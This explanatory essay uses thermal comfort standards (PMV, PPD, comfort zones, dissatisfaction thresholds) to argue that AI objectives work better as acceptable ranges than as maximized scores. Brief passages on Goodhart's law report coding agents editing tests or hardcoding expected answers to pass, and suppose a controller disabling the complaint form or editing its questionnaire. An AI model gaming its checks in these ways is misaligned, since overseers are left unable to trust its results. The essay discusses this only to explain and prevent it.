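# Specifying acceptable ranges instead of targets: what thermal comfort standards teach about AI objectives

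## Targets, ranges and the terms of thermal comfort

A thermal comfort standard specifies the indoor conditions that most people in a space should find acceptable. Engineers use these standards to size heating and cooling equipment and to check designs before construction, and building operators use them to check whether the finished rooms suit their occupants. A standard sets out acceptable combinations of temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity rather than a single correct temperature, and it allows for a certain share of people being dissatisfied. Designers of AI systems also have to specify what a system should achieve, but they commonly pick a measure of success and train the system to maximize it.

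### One thermostat, three instructions

In an open-plan office with one thermostat, the facility manager could tell the heating controller in winter to "reach 22 °C", "stay between 20 and 24 °C", or "make people as comfortable as possible". A loss function makes the difference between these instructions exact. It assigns a number to every outcome, with larger numbers for worse outcomes.

"Reach 22 °C" specifies a setpoint, the single temperature the system must reach. The loss is zero at 22 °C and rises as the room gets warmer or cooler. A common choice of loss is the squared distance, (T − 22)², where T is the room temperature. This gives a loss of 1 at 21 or 23 °C and 4 at 20 or 24 °C. A room at 22.3 °C has a higher loss than a room at 22.1 °C, even if nobody in the office could feel the difference.

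The instruction "stay between 20 and 24 °C" gives a loss curve with a flat bottom. The loss is zero within the range and rises outside it, for example by one for each degree beyond the nearer limit: max(0, 20 − T, T − 24). Because 20.5 °C and 23.5 °C are equally good, another consideration, such as the energy bill, can determine the temperature within the range. Bjarne Olesen, a professor emeritus at the Technical University of Denmark, gives 20 to 24 °C as the European standard's winter range for occupants with a "medium" level of expectation, and he considers drift within it acceptable. The range assumes seated work in winter clothing; for summer clothing it moves to 23 to 26 °C. It also refers to operative temperature, which combines the temperature of the air with that of the surrounding surfaces. A sensor that measures only air temperature can therefore show a value within the range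 while the operative temperature next to a cold window is below it.

A target and a range can share a midpoint but still require a controller to do different things. *Transient aspects of thermal comfort according to the EN 16798-1*, by the TU Dresden engineers Seifert, Schinke and Beyer, treats 22 °C as the reference room temperature in the international and European standards, which also set a band around it.

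The instruction "Make people as comfortable as possible" doesn't specify a temperature. It requires a comfort score, perhaps the average answer on a questionnaire or the number of hours without a complaint. A higher score is always better, and no level is set as enough. A questionnaire does have a top grade, but forty people in one office will hardly ever all give it on the same day, so there is almost always something left to gain. The instruction's one clear advantage is that it directly specifies what the manager actually wants, whereas the other two specify a temperature and rely on comfort to follow.

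### The standards and their writers

The best-known comfort standard is Standard 55, *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2023), from ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers. It covers four properties of the room (temperature, thermal radiation, humidity and air speed) and two of the person (activity and clothing). Users are meant to apply all the criteria together. The standard applies to healthy adults in indoor spaces designed for stays of at least 15 minutes. It does not cover noise, lighting or air quality, and nobody may use it to override a safety or health requirement. Because clothing and activity vary among occupants, ASHRAE does not mandate any operating setpoint.

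A standing committee writes the text. The list ASHRAE (2026) printed with a recent amendment names 24 people, ten of whom can vote. Members must be technically qualified in the subject, but only the chair and vice-chair must belong to ASHRAE, which tries to balance the interests represented. Drafts go out for public review, and approval then requires consensus. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) defines consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, together with an effort to resolve every objection. The acceptable range in an office is therefore partly negotiated, and the procedure for negotiating it is public.

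ASHRAE first published Standard 55 in 1966 and has revised it continuously through addenda since 2004. The 2023 edition remains current, with two addenda that ASHRAE and ANSI approved on 31 August 2026. Both concern the questions building operators ask occupants. The first adds an optional survey question on "thermal disposition", meaning whether people think they feel the cold or the heat more than others do. ASHRAE suggests using the answers to decide who might need a personal fan or heater, or a different seat.

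The second addendum, also from ASHRAE (2026), changes how many people have to answer a survey before it counts. With P people in the target population, the minimum is now 96 / (1 + 95/P), rounded up. That comes to 50 answers for a population of 100 and 88 for a population of 1,000, enough for a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Under the old rule, if a survey went to more than 45 people, over 35% of them had to reply. A survey of all 1,000 occupants needed more than 350 replies, and a survey of 100 needed 36. ASHRAE presents the change as relief for large buildings, but it makes the requirement stricter for a building of 100 people.

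The international counterpart is ISO 7730, from the International Organization for Standardization. The committee responsible for it works on the ergonomics of the physical environment, including heat stress and cold stress. The fourth edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), replaced a twenty-year-old version. It corrects the computer program for the main calculation and drops the earlier text on long-term evaluation, adaptation and diversity. ISO now refers readers to companion documents for national or geographical differences and for people with disabilities. ISO (2026) has since added a separate technical report on how people adapt to indoor climates.

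In Europe most designers meet these criteria through EN 16798-1:2019, which takes its comfort limits from ISO 7730 and sorts them into four categories by how much occupants expect. It also covers air quality, lighting and acoustics. The British Standards Institution lists its edition, *Energy performance of buildings. Ventilation for buildings* (2019), as current but under review. Seifert and colleagues describe a plan to renumber the standard and split it into five parts, one solely on thermal comfort. Olesen (2026), in *Indoor Environmental Quality*, expects the new version in 2028 or 2029.

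Comfort standards are not binding until a regulator adopts them, as the National Academies' *Health and Safety Impacts of Aircraft Cabin Temperatures* (2026) explains. According to Olesen, European Union member states must put requirements for the indoor environment into their building regulations in 2026, and the accompanying guidance recommends the "medium" category for new buildings. Building codes elsewhere aim to prevent illness and injury rather than ensure comfort, and the air temperatures they require are minimums. ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, a guide for building owners, gives the examples of 22 °C in Canada and 68 °F (20 °C) in the United States, and objects that in practice these minimums have become maximums. If this is right, builders are treating a one-sided limit as a target.

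### Four questions about one room

Thermal comfort research relies on people's own reports. Researchers most often ask people to rate how warm or cool they feel at that moment on a seven-point scale.

Zero means that the person feels neutral. Positive votes are for warmth, from +1 for "slightly warm" through +2 for "warm" to +3 for "hot". Negative votes are for coolness, from −1 for "slightly cool" through −2 for "cool" to −3 for "cold".

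Researchers call the answer a thermal sensation vote. ASHRAE 55 and ISO 7730 include a method for predicting the average vote of a large group from physical measurements. This prediction is called the predicted mean vote, or PMV.

A sensation vote records how warm or cool a person feels, but not whether they mind. A preference question asks whether they would like to be warmer, cooler or neither, and an acceptability question asks whether the conditions are acceptable. A satisfaction question asks for a grade. *Surveys to assess thermal comfort*, from the comfort-calculation software library pythermalcomfort, describes surveys with grades from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". No official wording settles which question to use. ISO's *Ergonomics of the physical environment* (2019, reconfirmed in 2025) gives principles for building scales of perception, comfort, preference, acceptability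 and tolerance, but deliberately standardizes none of them.

In practice, researchers have often asked only the first question and inferred the rest. Schiller, an architecture researcher at the University of California, describes the usual shortcut of counting anyone who votes slightly cool, neutral or slightly warm as satisfied, and everyone else as dissatisfied. In *Thermal comfort in naturally ventilated buildings*, de Dear and Brager (2002) pointed out that an earlier edition of Standard 55, whose stated aim was conditions acceptable to at least 80% of occupants, never precisely defined "acceptable". Researchers had agreed to treat it as a synonym for "satisfied", and to infer satisfaction from votes in the middle of the sensation scale.

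Three imaginary colleagues show how the shortcut can fail. Ana votes "slightly cool", likes it that way and wants no change. Ben votes "neutral" but would rather be a little warmer. Chris has just walked in from the snow, votes "warm" and is delighted. The shortcut counts Ana and Ben as satisfied and Chris as dissatisfied, yet only Ben wants the room to change. The same mismatch can appear in a group's average. De Dear and Brager distinguish the neutral temperature, at which people feel neither warm nor cool, from the temperature they prefer, and in air-conditioned buildings the two could differ by as much as 1 °C. Anyone who sets limits from votes has to decide whether the limits should keep people near the neutral temperature or the preferred one.

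### When the measure and the aim come apart

The facility manager wants her colleagues to be comfortable, but the objective she writes into a controller has to be a temperature, a predicted vote or a count of complaints. An objective is misspecified when it differs from what the people concerned want, so that pursuing it can give bad results. A small misspecification may do no harm for years, but it causes trouble when something pursues the objective hard.

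Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. To see why, suppose the measured score is the true value plus an error. Among ordinary outcomes the errors are small, so a high score is decent evidence of a good result. But a search for the highest score also selects for errors that inflate the score. The more options the search covers, the more likely it is to find one whose high score comes mostly from error.

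Suppose the office controller is scored on keeping complaints low. If it can only adjust the heating, it will lower complaints by making people more comfortable. If it can also change the complaint form, it can lower them more easily without improving comfort. Some coding agents already do something similar. Developers often train and grade these agents by running automatic tests on their programs, because programs that pass usually work. Some agents have raised their scores by editing the tests, or by writing code that returns the expected answers without doing the computation, so the tests pass even though the software does not work.

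Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that more careful drafting cannot solve this problem for general-purpose AI. Human goals are too hard to express formally, so some misspecification will always remain. Training adds a second gap, because a model learns from limited data with limited computing power and never satisfies even the written objective exactly. Under strong optimization, they argue, the score and the developer's real interest can start to move in opposite directions, and nobody can predict when. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize. The argument is weakest on how soon the turning point comes. Maier and colleagues call the bad outcome the plausible default, which is a judgment about how the errors in real objectives behave.

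If the measure is least trustworthy at extreme scores, it makes sense to stop rewarding them, and a flat-bottomed loss looks attractive for this purpose. If the manager accepts up to three complaints a week, a week with three scores as well as a week with none, and disabling the complaint form brings no extra reward. The writer of the objective also has less to specify, because she only has to say which outcomes are good enough rather than rank them all.

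The range has to be one that the system can reach by acceptable means. If heating the building properly still leaves ten complaints a week, and the range allows fewer, the system again has an incentive to disable the complaint form. A range also does not fix a poor choice of variable. ASHRAE stresses in its guide for owners that a thermostat is not a proxy for comfort, because it does not sense everything that people sense, and this is true whether the thermostat is set to a single temperature or a range.

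### Good enough as a rule of choice

In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued that people seldom have the information or computing power to find the best option, so they *satisfice*: they set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for instance, settles on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without working out what every possible buyer might pay. The aspiration level can rise when good offers come easily and fall when they do not. AI researchers later borrowed the word for agents that accept any option whose score passes a threshold. A comfort zone is a little more demanding than a single threshold because it sets upper and lower limits on several variables at once.

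Simon's account leaves open how to choose an aspiration level when one person sets it for many others. Comfort engineers have worked on that problem since the 1960s. They choose variables, decide how much dissatisfaction to tolerate, set limits, observe how occupants adjust the thermostat and program the resulting range into a controller. Which of these steps would help someone write an objective for an AI agent? One difference is that an agent with access to the office computers might edit the questionnaire that its range came from, which a boiler cannot do.

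## Choosing the variables and combining them into a comfort zone

*Thermal Comfort*, a booklet from the measuring-equipment maker Innova AirTech Instruments (1997), explains that people sense how fast their bodies lose heat rather than sensing room temperature directly. Comfort engineers therefore include every variable that substantially affects the body's heat balance. All six quantities that Standard 55 covers meet this criterion.

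### The six inputs

The first two inputs are air temperature and mean radiant temperature, both in °C. Mean radiant temperature is the temperature at which surrounding surfaces, if all equally warm, would exchange the same radiant heat with a person as the real room does. One degree of it often matters as much as one degree of air temperature. It also includes the effect of sunshine. In an example from ASHRAE's *What's in the Thermal Comfort Tool?*, sun falling on an occupant through a window adds 15 °C to the mean radiant temperature and puts an otherwise acceptable office outside the comfort zone.

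Humidity, measured as a percentage or a vapour pressure in pascals, affects how easily moisture evaporates from the skin and lungs. Air speed, measured in metres per second, affects how quickly air carries heat away.

Engineers measure the insulation of clothing in clo. One clo is 0.155 m²·°C/W, about the insulation of a business suit, and a naked person has 0 clo. ASHRAE's handbook chapter on thermal comfort gives 0.57 clo for trousers and a short-sleeved shirt. The value also depends on what the wearer is doing. Sitting in a cushioned executive chair can add 0.15 clo, while walking at 90 steps a minute cuts a suit from 1 clo to 0.48.

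The unit of activity is the met. One met is 58.15 watts of body heat per square metre of skin, the output of a person sitting at rest. Office work is about 1.2 met and walking at 5 km/h is 3.4. Innova recommends averaging activity over the past hour because the body warms up and cools down slowly.

Age and sex are not on the list. In the experiments that ASHRAE's handbook reviews, men and women preferred almost the same conditions, as did younger and older adults. The handbook suggests that women often prefer warmer rooms partly because they often wear lighter clothes, which the clothing input already covers. These findings are about group averages, and individuals of the same age and sex still differ.

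### From heat balance to a predicted vote

The Danish engineer Ole Fanger combined the six inputs into one number, the PMV, in 1970. His method compares the heat a person produces with the heat they would lose if they were comfortable.

In an example summer office, everyone wears clothing with an insulation value of 0.5 clo and works at 1.2 met. The air and the surfaces are at 24.5 °C, the humidity is 60%, and air moves past the body at 0.1 m/s. Each person produces 1.2 × 58.15 = 69.8 watts per square metre of skin. People lift and move very little at a desk, so practically all of this becomes heat.

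Calculating the heat loss takes more care. The body keeps its temperature steady by sweating, shivering and changing the blood flow to the skin, so a real occupant can lose heat as fast as they produce it even in many uncomfortable rooms. Fanger therefore calculated the loss for an imaginary occupant whose skin temperature and sweat rate stay at the values that comfortable people have at the same activity. For office work, that means skin at just under 34 °C and very little sweat.

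In the summer office, this imaginary person loses 48.8 W/m² by radiation and convection from clothing and bare skin. Another 10.4 leaves as moisture diffusing through the skin, 4.9 through sweat and 5.7 through breathing. The total is 69.8, which equals the heat produced. If the room warms to 26 °C, the total loss falls to 61.1, leaving a surplus of 8.7 W/m². Fanger called this difference the thermal load, L. A positive load means that a real occupant would have to sweat more or let their skin warm up, and a negative load means that they would have to sweat less or let their skin cool.

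The last step turns the load into a vote:

PMV = (0.303 · e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

M is heat production in W/m². At office activity the bracketed term is 0.053, so a load of 8.7 gives a predicted vote of +0.46, about halfway between "neutral" and "slightly warm".

Fanger fitted the constants in the bracket to the votes of people in climate chambers rather than deriving them from physics. Heat-transfer physics largely determines how much of a rise in air temperature a breeze can offset, but he needed the votes to find how large a load feels "slightly warm". Innova puts the number of subjects at more than 1,300, while the National Academies describe a study of 1,600 college-age participants as the model's main basis. Most of the data came from subjects who had spent three hours in constant conditions.

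### The comfort zone and its moving limits

Standard 55 sets the comfort zone at a PMV between −0.5 and +0.5, which keeps predicted dissatisfaction to at most 10%. At office activity, this allows a thermal load of up to 9.5 W/m² in either direction. The zone is a six-dimensional region containing every combination of the six inputs that gives a PMV within those limits. To get a temperature range, an engineer fixes the other inputs and finds the temperatures at which PMV reaches −0.5 and +0.5.

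Fanger's equation gives these limits for 1.2 met, with air and surfaces at the same temperature:

| Conditions | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 clo, 0.1 m/s, 60% humidity | 22.8 °C | 26.1 °C |
| Clothing raised to 1.0 clo | 19.0 °C | 23.5 °C |
| Air speed raised to 0.3 m/s | 24.4 °C | 27.2 °C |
| Humidity lowered to 30% | 23.5 °C | 26.9 °C |

The top row, rounded, matches the 23 to 26 °C range that European designers use in summer. Putting on a suit lowers both limits and widens the range, because insulation makes people less sensitive to room temperature. Faster air raises both limits and narrows the range. Halving the humidity moves the limits by less than a degree.

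A quicker rule in ASHRAE's handbook lowers both limits by 1 °F (0.56 °C) for every extra 0.1 clo of clothing. For the suit, the limits drop by 2.8 °C, which is between the two shifts in the table. The handbook also allows an upper limit as much as 3 °C higher when the air moves faster, for lightly dressed people doing sedentary work.

Because the inputs can compensate for one another, a designer can often choose the cheapest correction. In one of ASHRAE's examples, a summer office is just outside the zone. Either lowering the humidity from 50% to 40% or raising the air speed from 0.10 to 0.15 m/s brings it back inside without changing the air temperature. In another example, the operator keeps an office cool for active workers whose clothing measures 1.05 clo, which puts colleagues sitting still in 0.54 clo outside the zone. ASHRAE suggests encouraging everyone to dress lightly and letting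 the room warm up, which also saves energy. The calculation treats changing clothes as equivalent to changing the air, but changing clothes requires the occupants' cooperation, and a workplace with uniforms or a strict dress code may not be able to do it.

### Limits that cannot be traded away

Fanger's model calculates one heat balance for the whole body, so extra heat at the head can cancel a loss at the feet. A person with a hot head and cold feet can have a predicted vote of zero and still be uncomfortable. ISO 7730 therefore covers four causes of local discomfort separately: draught, uneven radiant heat, a difference in air temperature between head and feet, and a floor that is too warm or too cold.

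Innova uses a bonfire on a cold day to illustrate the problem. After a while your back becomes uncomfortably cold, and moving closer to the fire doesn't help because heating the whole body doesn't remove the difference between its two sides.

A 1979 experiment described in ASHRAE's handbook tested this for air temperature. Olesen and his colleagues seated people one at a time in a climate chamber with warmer air at head height than at the ankles. The subjects could change the overall temperature whenever they wanted, but the researchers kept the difference between head and ankles fixed. Everyone could therefore reach thermal neutrality, so any remaining complaint had to come from the difference. Innova reports that a difference of 3 °C left 5% of people dissatisfied, and ISO 7730 adopted 3 °C as its limit for seated people.

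Innova also lists other limits from the ISO standard of the 1990s. The radiant temperatures on opposite sides of a person may differ by up to 10 °C because of a cold window, but only 5 °C because of a warm ceiling, which people tolerate less well. Floors must be between 19 and 29 °C for people wearing shoes. Draughts at the neck or ankles must bother fewer than 15% of occupants. A room has to meet all of these limits as well as the PMV range, so a perfect PMV does not make up for a floor that is too cold.

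Air speed appears in both parts of the specification. A breeze across the whole body can offset a warm room, but air on the neck or ankles can also be a draught. ASHRAE defines a draught as an unwanted flow of air, and notes that people welcome the same flow when they want to be cooler. A designer therefore has to set the draught limit partly according to how warm the occupants already are.

The distinction matters for AI objectives because when a designer adds several measures into one score, a gain on any of them can offset a loss on another. A coding agent scored on speed, readability and security could make up for a security hole by writing faster code. Giving security its own limit prevents this, provided the test for security is sound.

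### Ranges narrower than the measurement error

ISO 7730 offers three classes of comfort rather than one range. The National Academies point out that the standard leaves the choice of class to the user. Li, Parkinson and colleagues (2019), in *A data-driven approach to defining acceptable temperature ranges in buildings*, list the temperatures that ISO recommends for a summer office with the same clothing, activity and humidity as in the example above:

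| Class | PMV range | Temperature range |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 to +0.2 | 24.5 ± 1.0 °C |
| B | −0.5 to +0.5 | 24.5 ± 1.5 °C |
| C | −0.7 to +0.7 | 24.5 ± 2.5 °C |

Class A is the strictest. Before field surveys can test whether it pleases more people, an inspector has to be able to tell whether a room belongs to it. That requires all six inputs, and each one has an error.

An error in estimating clothing can by itself shift the PMV by almost as much as Class A allows. According to ASHRAE's handbook, estimates from clothing tables are typically accurate to about 20% when the outfit closely matches one in the table, and to about 25% when the engineer adds up individual garments. Suppose the occupants of the summer office wear 0.6 clo and the inspector writes down 0.5. At 24.5 °C, the inspector calculates a PMV of zero, but the true value is +0.18. Class A ends at +0.2, so a small further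 error in temperature or activity would be enough to put the room in the wrong class.

d'Ambrosio Alfano, Palella and Riccio (2011), in *The Role of Measurement Accuracy on the Thermal Environment Assessment*, examined how errors in all six inputs affect the PMV. They found that the widths of the ISO classes are close to the uncertainty from the measuring devices, which often makes classification "a random operation". *A sensitivity analysis of the PMV index* likewise found the class A range in a draft European standard almost equal to the instrument error. The difficulty is greatest near a class boundary. A room well outside class C will fail however the errors fall, but a room near the edge of class A may pass on one day and fail on the next without having changed.

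In *Uncertainty in the evaluation of the Predicted Mean Vote index*, Ricciu and Galatioto used Monte Carlo analysis, repeating the PMV calculation many times with inputs varied at random according to their likely errors. This gives a spread of possible PMVs instead of a single value. They conclude that carrying the uncertainty through the calculation would be most useful between −0.2 and +0.2, the range of class A. An inspector can use the spread to judge how confident to be in a classification, but it doesn't make the instruments more precise.

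Li and colleagues describe ISO's temperature ranges as a response to the measurement problem, since temperature is much easier to check than PMV. But the temperature and PMV ranges don't match exactly. At 25.5 °C, the top of the class A temperature range, Fanger's equation gives a PMV of about +0.3, which is outside the class A PMV range.

An inspector could reduce false passes by shrinking the acceptable range by the size of the measurement error and accepting only rooms within the smaller range. This would leave almost nothing of the class A range, so its users need either better measurements or a wider range.

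### Limits of different seriousness

Conditions outside a comfort zone can range from slightly too warm to hot enough to risk heat exhaustion, and Fanger's model is not suited to finding where the danger begins. ISO (2005) recommended it mainly for predicted votes between −2 and +2 and air speeds up to 1 m/s. The model also assumes that all sweat evaporates, so it can underestimate discomfort when people are active in humid air.

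The National Academies committee that studied aircraft cabins in 2026 therefore combined several standards into a set of nested zones. The comfort zone, with a PMV from −0.5 to +0.5, is in the middle. On either side are zones of hot and cold discomfort, where the committee expects some or most people to be uncomfortable, but typically without a health risk to healthy adults. The heat stress and cold stress zones are further out and raise health concerns.

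To define where heat stress starts, the committee used a workplace guideline based on a different index, the wet bulb globe temperature. Indoors, this index equals 0.7 times the reading of a wet thermometer plus 0.3 times the reading of a thermometer inside a black globe. For workers who are not used to heat, the guideline sets an action limit of 60.0 − 14.1 · log₁₀(M), where M is now the whole body's heat production in watts. For a person producing 240 watts, roughly as much as a busy flight attendant, the limit is 26.4 °C on this index. For cold stress, the committee calculated the least clothing that would keep a person from cooling beyond a safe point.

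In dry or moderately humid air, the temperature can rise somewhat above the comfort limit before heat stress begins, so an operator has a margin for error. That margin shrinks as humidity rises, and the comfort model is least reliable in humid air. The committee also acknowledges that its boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, because people pass gradually from comfort to discomfort and from discomfort to stress.

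Even the innermost zone cannot always accommodate everyone, but one range for the whole cabin works much better when people can make small adjustments to their own clothing and airflow. With typical clothing of 0.6 clo, the comfort zones of a busy flight attendant at 2.3 met and a seated passenger at 1.2 met do not overlap. If the attendant wears 0.4 clo and the passenger 1.0, the zones overlap almost completely. Individual air outlets also help. The committee cites experiments by Du and colleagues in which the strongest airflow lowered the thermal sensation vote by 0.5 to 0.65, equivalent to moving the zones by roughly 2 to 3 °C.

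The committee then compared its zones with the separate ASHRAE standard for aircraft. That standard raises its upper temperature limit to 29.4 °C when an aircraft is on the ground with all its entertainment systems running. The committee found no physiological basis for the exception, which probably reflects operational constraints. In dry air, 29.4 °C may cause no more than discomfort, but at high humidity it can fall within or near the heat stress zone for a busy attendant. The exception has no humidity condition, so an airline can comply with the standard even when the air is humid.

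## Deciding how many people may be dissatisfied

The PMV limits of ±0.5 in Standard 55 depend on a decision to accept about one dissatisfied occupant in ten at the edge of the comfort zone. A stricter committee could have used the same physics and drawn a smaller zone.

### From the average vote to the share dissatisfied

Fanger fitted a curve that converts the predicted mean vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied, or PPD:

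PPD = 100 − 95 · e^(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²)

For a PMV of 0.5, the exponent is −0.0021 − 0.0545 = −0.0566. Raising e to that power gives 0.945, so the PPD is 100 − 95 × 0.945 = 10.2%. Because the formula contains only even powers of PMV, a room that is half a vote too cool has the same PPD as one that is half a vote too warm.

| PMV | PPD | Where standards use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | |
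| ±0.2 | 5.8% | ISO class A |
| ±0.5 | 10.2% | ISO class B and Standard 55 |
| ±0.7 | 15.3% | ISO class C |
| ±1.0 | 26.1% | |

Fanger used the usual shortcut of counting everyone outside the three middle votes as dissatisfied. In *Comparison of Measured and Predicted Comfort in Office Buildings*, Schiller let office workers choose any point on the scale and put the cut-offs at −1.5 and +1.5.

The PPD never falls below 5% because people differ. The National Academies note that in a large group, votes can range from "cold" to "hot" even when everyone wears the same clothes and does the same work in the same room. Suppose the votes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.77. With an average vote of zero, about 2.5% are above +1.5 and 2.5% are below −1.5. Warming the room enough to raise the average vote to +0.5 puts about 9.5% above +1.5 and leaves 0.5% below −1.5, for a total of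 10%. The same bell curve gives 15% at a PMV of 0.7 and 26% at 1.0, almost exactly Fanger's figures.

Changing the thermostat setting moves this curve along the scale but doesn't narrow it, so warming the room for the people who feel coldest makes others too hot. In the summer office from the previous section, one point on the scale corresponds to about 3.3 °C, so a standard deviation of 0.77 is about 2.5 °C.

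The PPD also changes very little near the middle of the zone. Moving a room from a PMV of 0.5 to 0.2 satisfies about four more people in a hundred, and moving it from 0.2 to zero satisfies fewer than one more. The 10% applies only at the edge of the zone, so if a room's PMV varied evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 over the year, its average PPD would be just under 7%.

### Where the 80% came from

Standard 55 aims for conditions that at least 80% of occupants find acceptable, although its PMV limits imply that 90% will. ASHRAE explained the difference in revisions from 2009. It allowed 10% for dissatisfaction with overall warmth, plus another 10% that "may occur on average" from local discomfort such as draughts and cold floors.

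The first 10% comes from Fanger's climate-chamber votes and the shortcut for counting them. The second 10% is an assumption. Researchers had measured each kind of local discomfort separately, but their results don't add up to 10%. The same revisions allow draughts to bother up to 20% of occupants, floors up to 10%, and uneven radiant heat and the temperature difference between head and feet up to 5% each. If each problem bothered different people, a room at all four limits would leave 40% of occupants uncomfortable. The second 10% is realistic only if most rooms stay well within the limits, or if several problems bother the same few people.

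Adding the two allowances also assumes that nobody experiences both overall and local discomfort. If the two were independent, 19% of people would be dissatisfied instead of 20%. The difference is small, but it shows that the 80% figure is a round number rather than a measurement.

Huizenga, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2006) point out in *Air quality and thermal comfort in office buildings* that the 1994 edition of ISO 7730 used the same PMV limits to recommend conditions that satisfy at least 90% of people, with no extra allowance for local discomfort. In the separate method that Standard 55 adopted for naturally ventilated buildings, de Dear and Brager assigned the whole 20% dissatisfied to overall warmth, which corresponds to an average vote of ±0.85. They had to infer acceptability from sensation votes because only a few of their field studies had asked about it directly, and those answers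 gave no statistically significant result.

The word "acceptable" remained vague too. Karmann, Schiavon and Arens (2018), in *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied*, quote the standard's circular definition of an acceptable environment as one that more than 80% of occupants find acceptable. They also found that the rule for counting satisfied people in long-term surveys had changed. The 2013 edition counted votes from "neutral" upwards on a seven-point satisfaction scale. The 2017 edition also counted "slightly dissatisfied", although an appendix permitted either method. Karmann and colleagues suggest that ASHRAE may have been trying to turn a question about satisfaction into one about acceptability.

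### How often buildings reach 80%

The Center for the Built Environment at the University of California, Berkeley, runs a long-standing online survey that asks office workers how satisfied they are with the temperature, on a scale from −3 ("very dissatisfied") to +3 ("very satisfied"). Huizenga and colleagues analysed 34,169 responses from 215 buildings, most of them in the United States. Even counting "neutral" as satisfied, they found that at least 80% of respondents were satisfied in only 11% of the buildings. The average across buildings was 59%.

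Karmann and colleagues later used responses from 52,980 people in 351 buildings and compared three ways of counting:

| Votes counted as satisfied | Buildings with at least 60% satisfied | At least 80% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to +3 | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| 0 to +3 | 47% | 8% | 1% |
| −1 to +3 | 83% | 22% | 12% |

The share of buildings that pass can rise from 2% to 22% without any change to the rooms, so a specification needs to set the question asked and the rule for counting answers, as well as the percentage. (The paper's abstract gives 33% instead of 22% for the most generous count at the 80% level.)

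Newer surveys haven't found much improvement. A review of twenty years of Berkeley data, summarized in officeinsight's *Research Design Connection*, put dissatisfaction with temperature at 39%. *Occupant satisfaction with the indoor environment in seven commercial buildings in Singapore* found 30% among 666 people in air-conditioned, green-certified buildings. Kent, Parkinson and Schiavon (2024), in *Indoor environmental quality in WELL-certified and LEED-certified buildings*, compared 1,634 responses from offices certified under WELL, which focuses on health, to 1,634 similar responses from offices certified under LEED, which focuses more on sustainability. Occupants of the WELL buildings were happier with the temperature, but it was still among the four lowest-rated items, along with noise and two kinds of privacy.

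These results don't show that Fanger's formula is wrong. Respondents described their general experience of a building rather than how they felt at one moment, and the analyses didn't establish whether the rooms were inside the comfort zone. People with a grievance may also be more likely to reply. A direct test has to compare votes with measurements taken at the same time, as the field studies in the next section do.

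Allowing some people to be dissatisfied with each aspect of a building can also leave very few satisfied with everything. *Common sources of occupant dissatisfaction with workspace environments in 600 office buildings* (2023) found that 81% of respondents disliked at least one aspect of their workspace, most often the acoustics. If each of five aspects satisfied 80% of people, and satisfaction with each was independent of the others, about 33% would be satisfied with all five.

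### Who the dissatisfied people are

Suppose an office has forty workers and a PPD of 10%, so four are dissatisfied at any time. If it is a different four each day, everyone has an uncomfortable day about once a fortnight. If it is always the same four, they are uncomfortable all year and the other thirty-six never are. The PPD is 10% in both cases, whether the four feel "warm" or unbearably hot. Similarly, a 5% error rate for an AI assistant could mean occasional mistakes for everyone or constant failure for the people who write in one particular language.

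In 2015, Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt of Maastricht University argued that the standards put women at a disadvantage. According to Science News' *Building standards aren’t to blame for chilly offices*, they measured 16 young women doing light office work and found an average metabolic rate of 48 W/m², compared with the standard value of 58, which is based on a 70-kilogram, 40-year-old man. The women were comfortable between 23 and 26 °C. Maastricht University's *Energy-efficient buildings by taking into account female metabolism* reports that women's metabolic rates are 20 to 35% lower than men's, a larger gap than the 17% between 48 and 58.

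According to Fanger's equation, if heat production in the summer office is 17% lower, the neutral temperature rises from 24.5 °C to about 26 °C. A room set for the standard man would then be about 1.5 °C too cool for the average woman.

ASHRAE objected that this misreads how the standard came about. In Building Design+Construction's *Difference in male-female thermal comfort is due to clothing, ASHRAE says*, Olesen, a former chair of the Standard 55 committee, pointed out that the original experiments had more than 1,000 subjects, half of them women, and that Kingma's experiment had no men for comparison. The European ventilation engineers' federation REHVA published the older results. Among 488 men and 488 women in the same light clothing, the men preferred 25.4 °C on average and the women 25.8 °C. In a smaller experiment with 32 of each, their preferences differed by only 0.1 °C. The women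 produced somewhat less heat, but they also had slightly cooler skin and lost less moisture.

The claim about the neutral temperature has a good answer. Fanger fitted his equation to the votes of both sexes, so using a lower metabolic rate for women without refitting it would correct for a difference that the votes already include. The 23 to 26 °C that suited Kingma's subjects is also the range European designers already use in summer.

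Later measurements disagree on whether metabolic rates differ between men and women. *Indirect calorimetry on the metabolic rate of sitting, standing and walking* found no difference, whereas *Indirect calorimetry of metabolic rate in college-age Japanese subjects* found lower rates in women for every activity except walking. Both found that the standards overestimate the heat people produce while sitting. Lower heat production doesn't necessarily mean that someone needs a warmer room. ScienceAlert describes an American trial with 28 participants in which the women tolerated temperatures about one degree lower than the men before their bodies had to respond to the cold, partly because body fat insulated them.

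But two groups can prefer the same temperature and still differ in how much deviation from it they tolerate. REHVA also cites a meta-analysis in which women were more likely than men to be dissatisfied (a ratio of 1.74) and more sensitive to departures from the best temperature, especially towards the cold. This matters more for a range than for a setpoint, because an office at the cool edge of the comfort zone may leave more women than men dissatisfied even if both would choose the same midpoint.

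Many American offices are cooler than that limit in summer. Science News cites a study of 100 offices that averaged 22.9 °C in summer and 23.4 °C in winter, although the standards recommend warmer offices in summer than in winter. Olesen blames the people who set the thermostats and suggests that some of them are men in suits.

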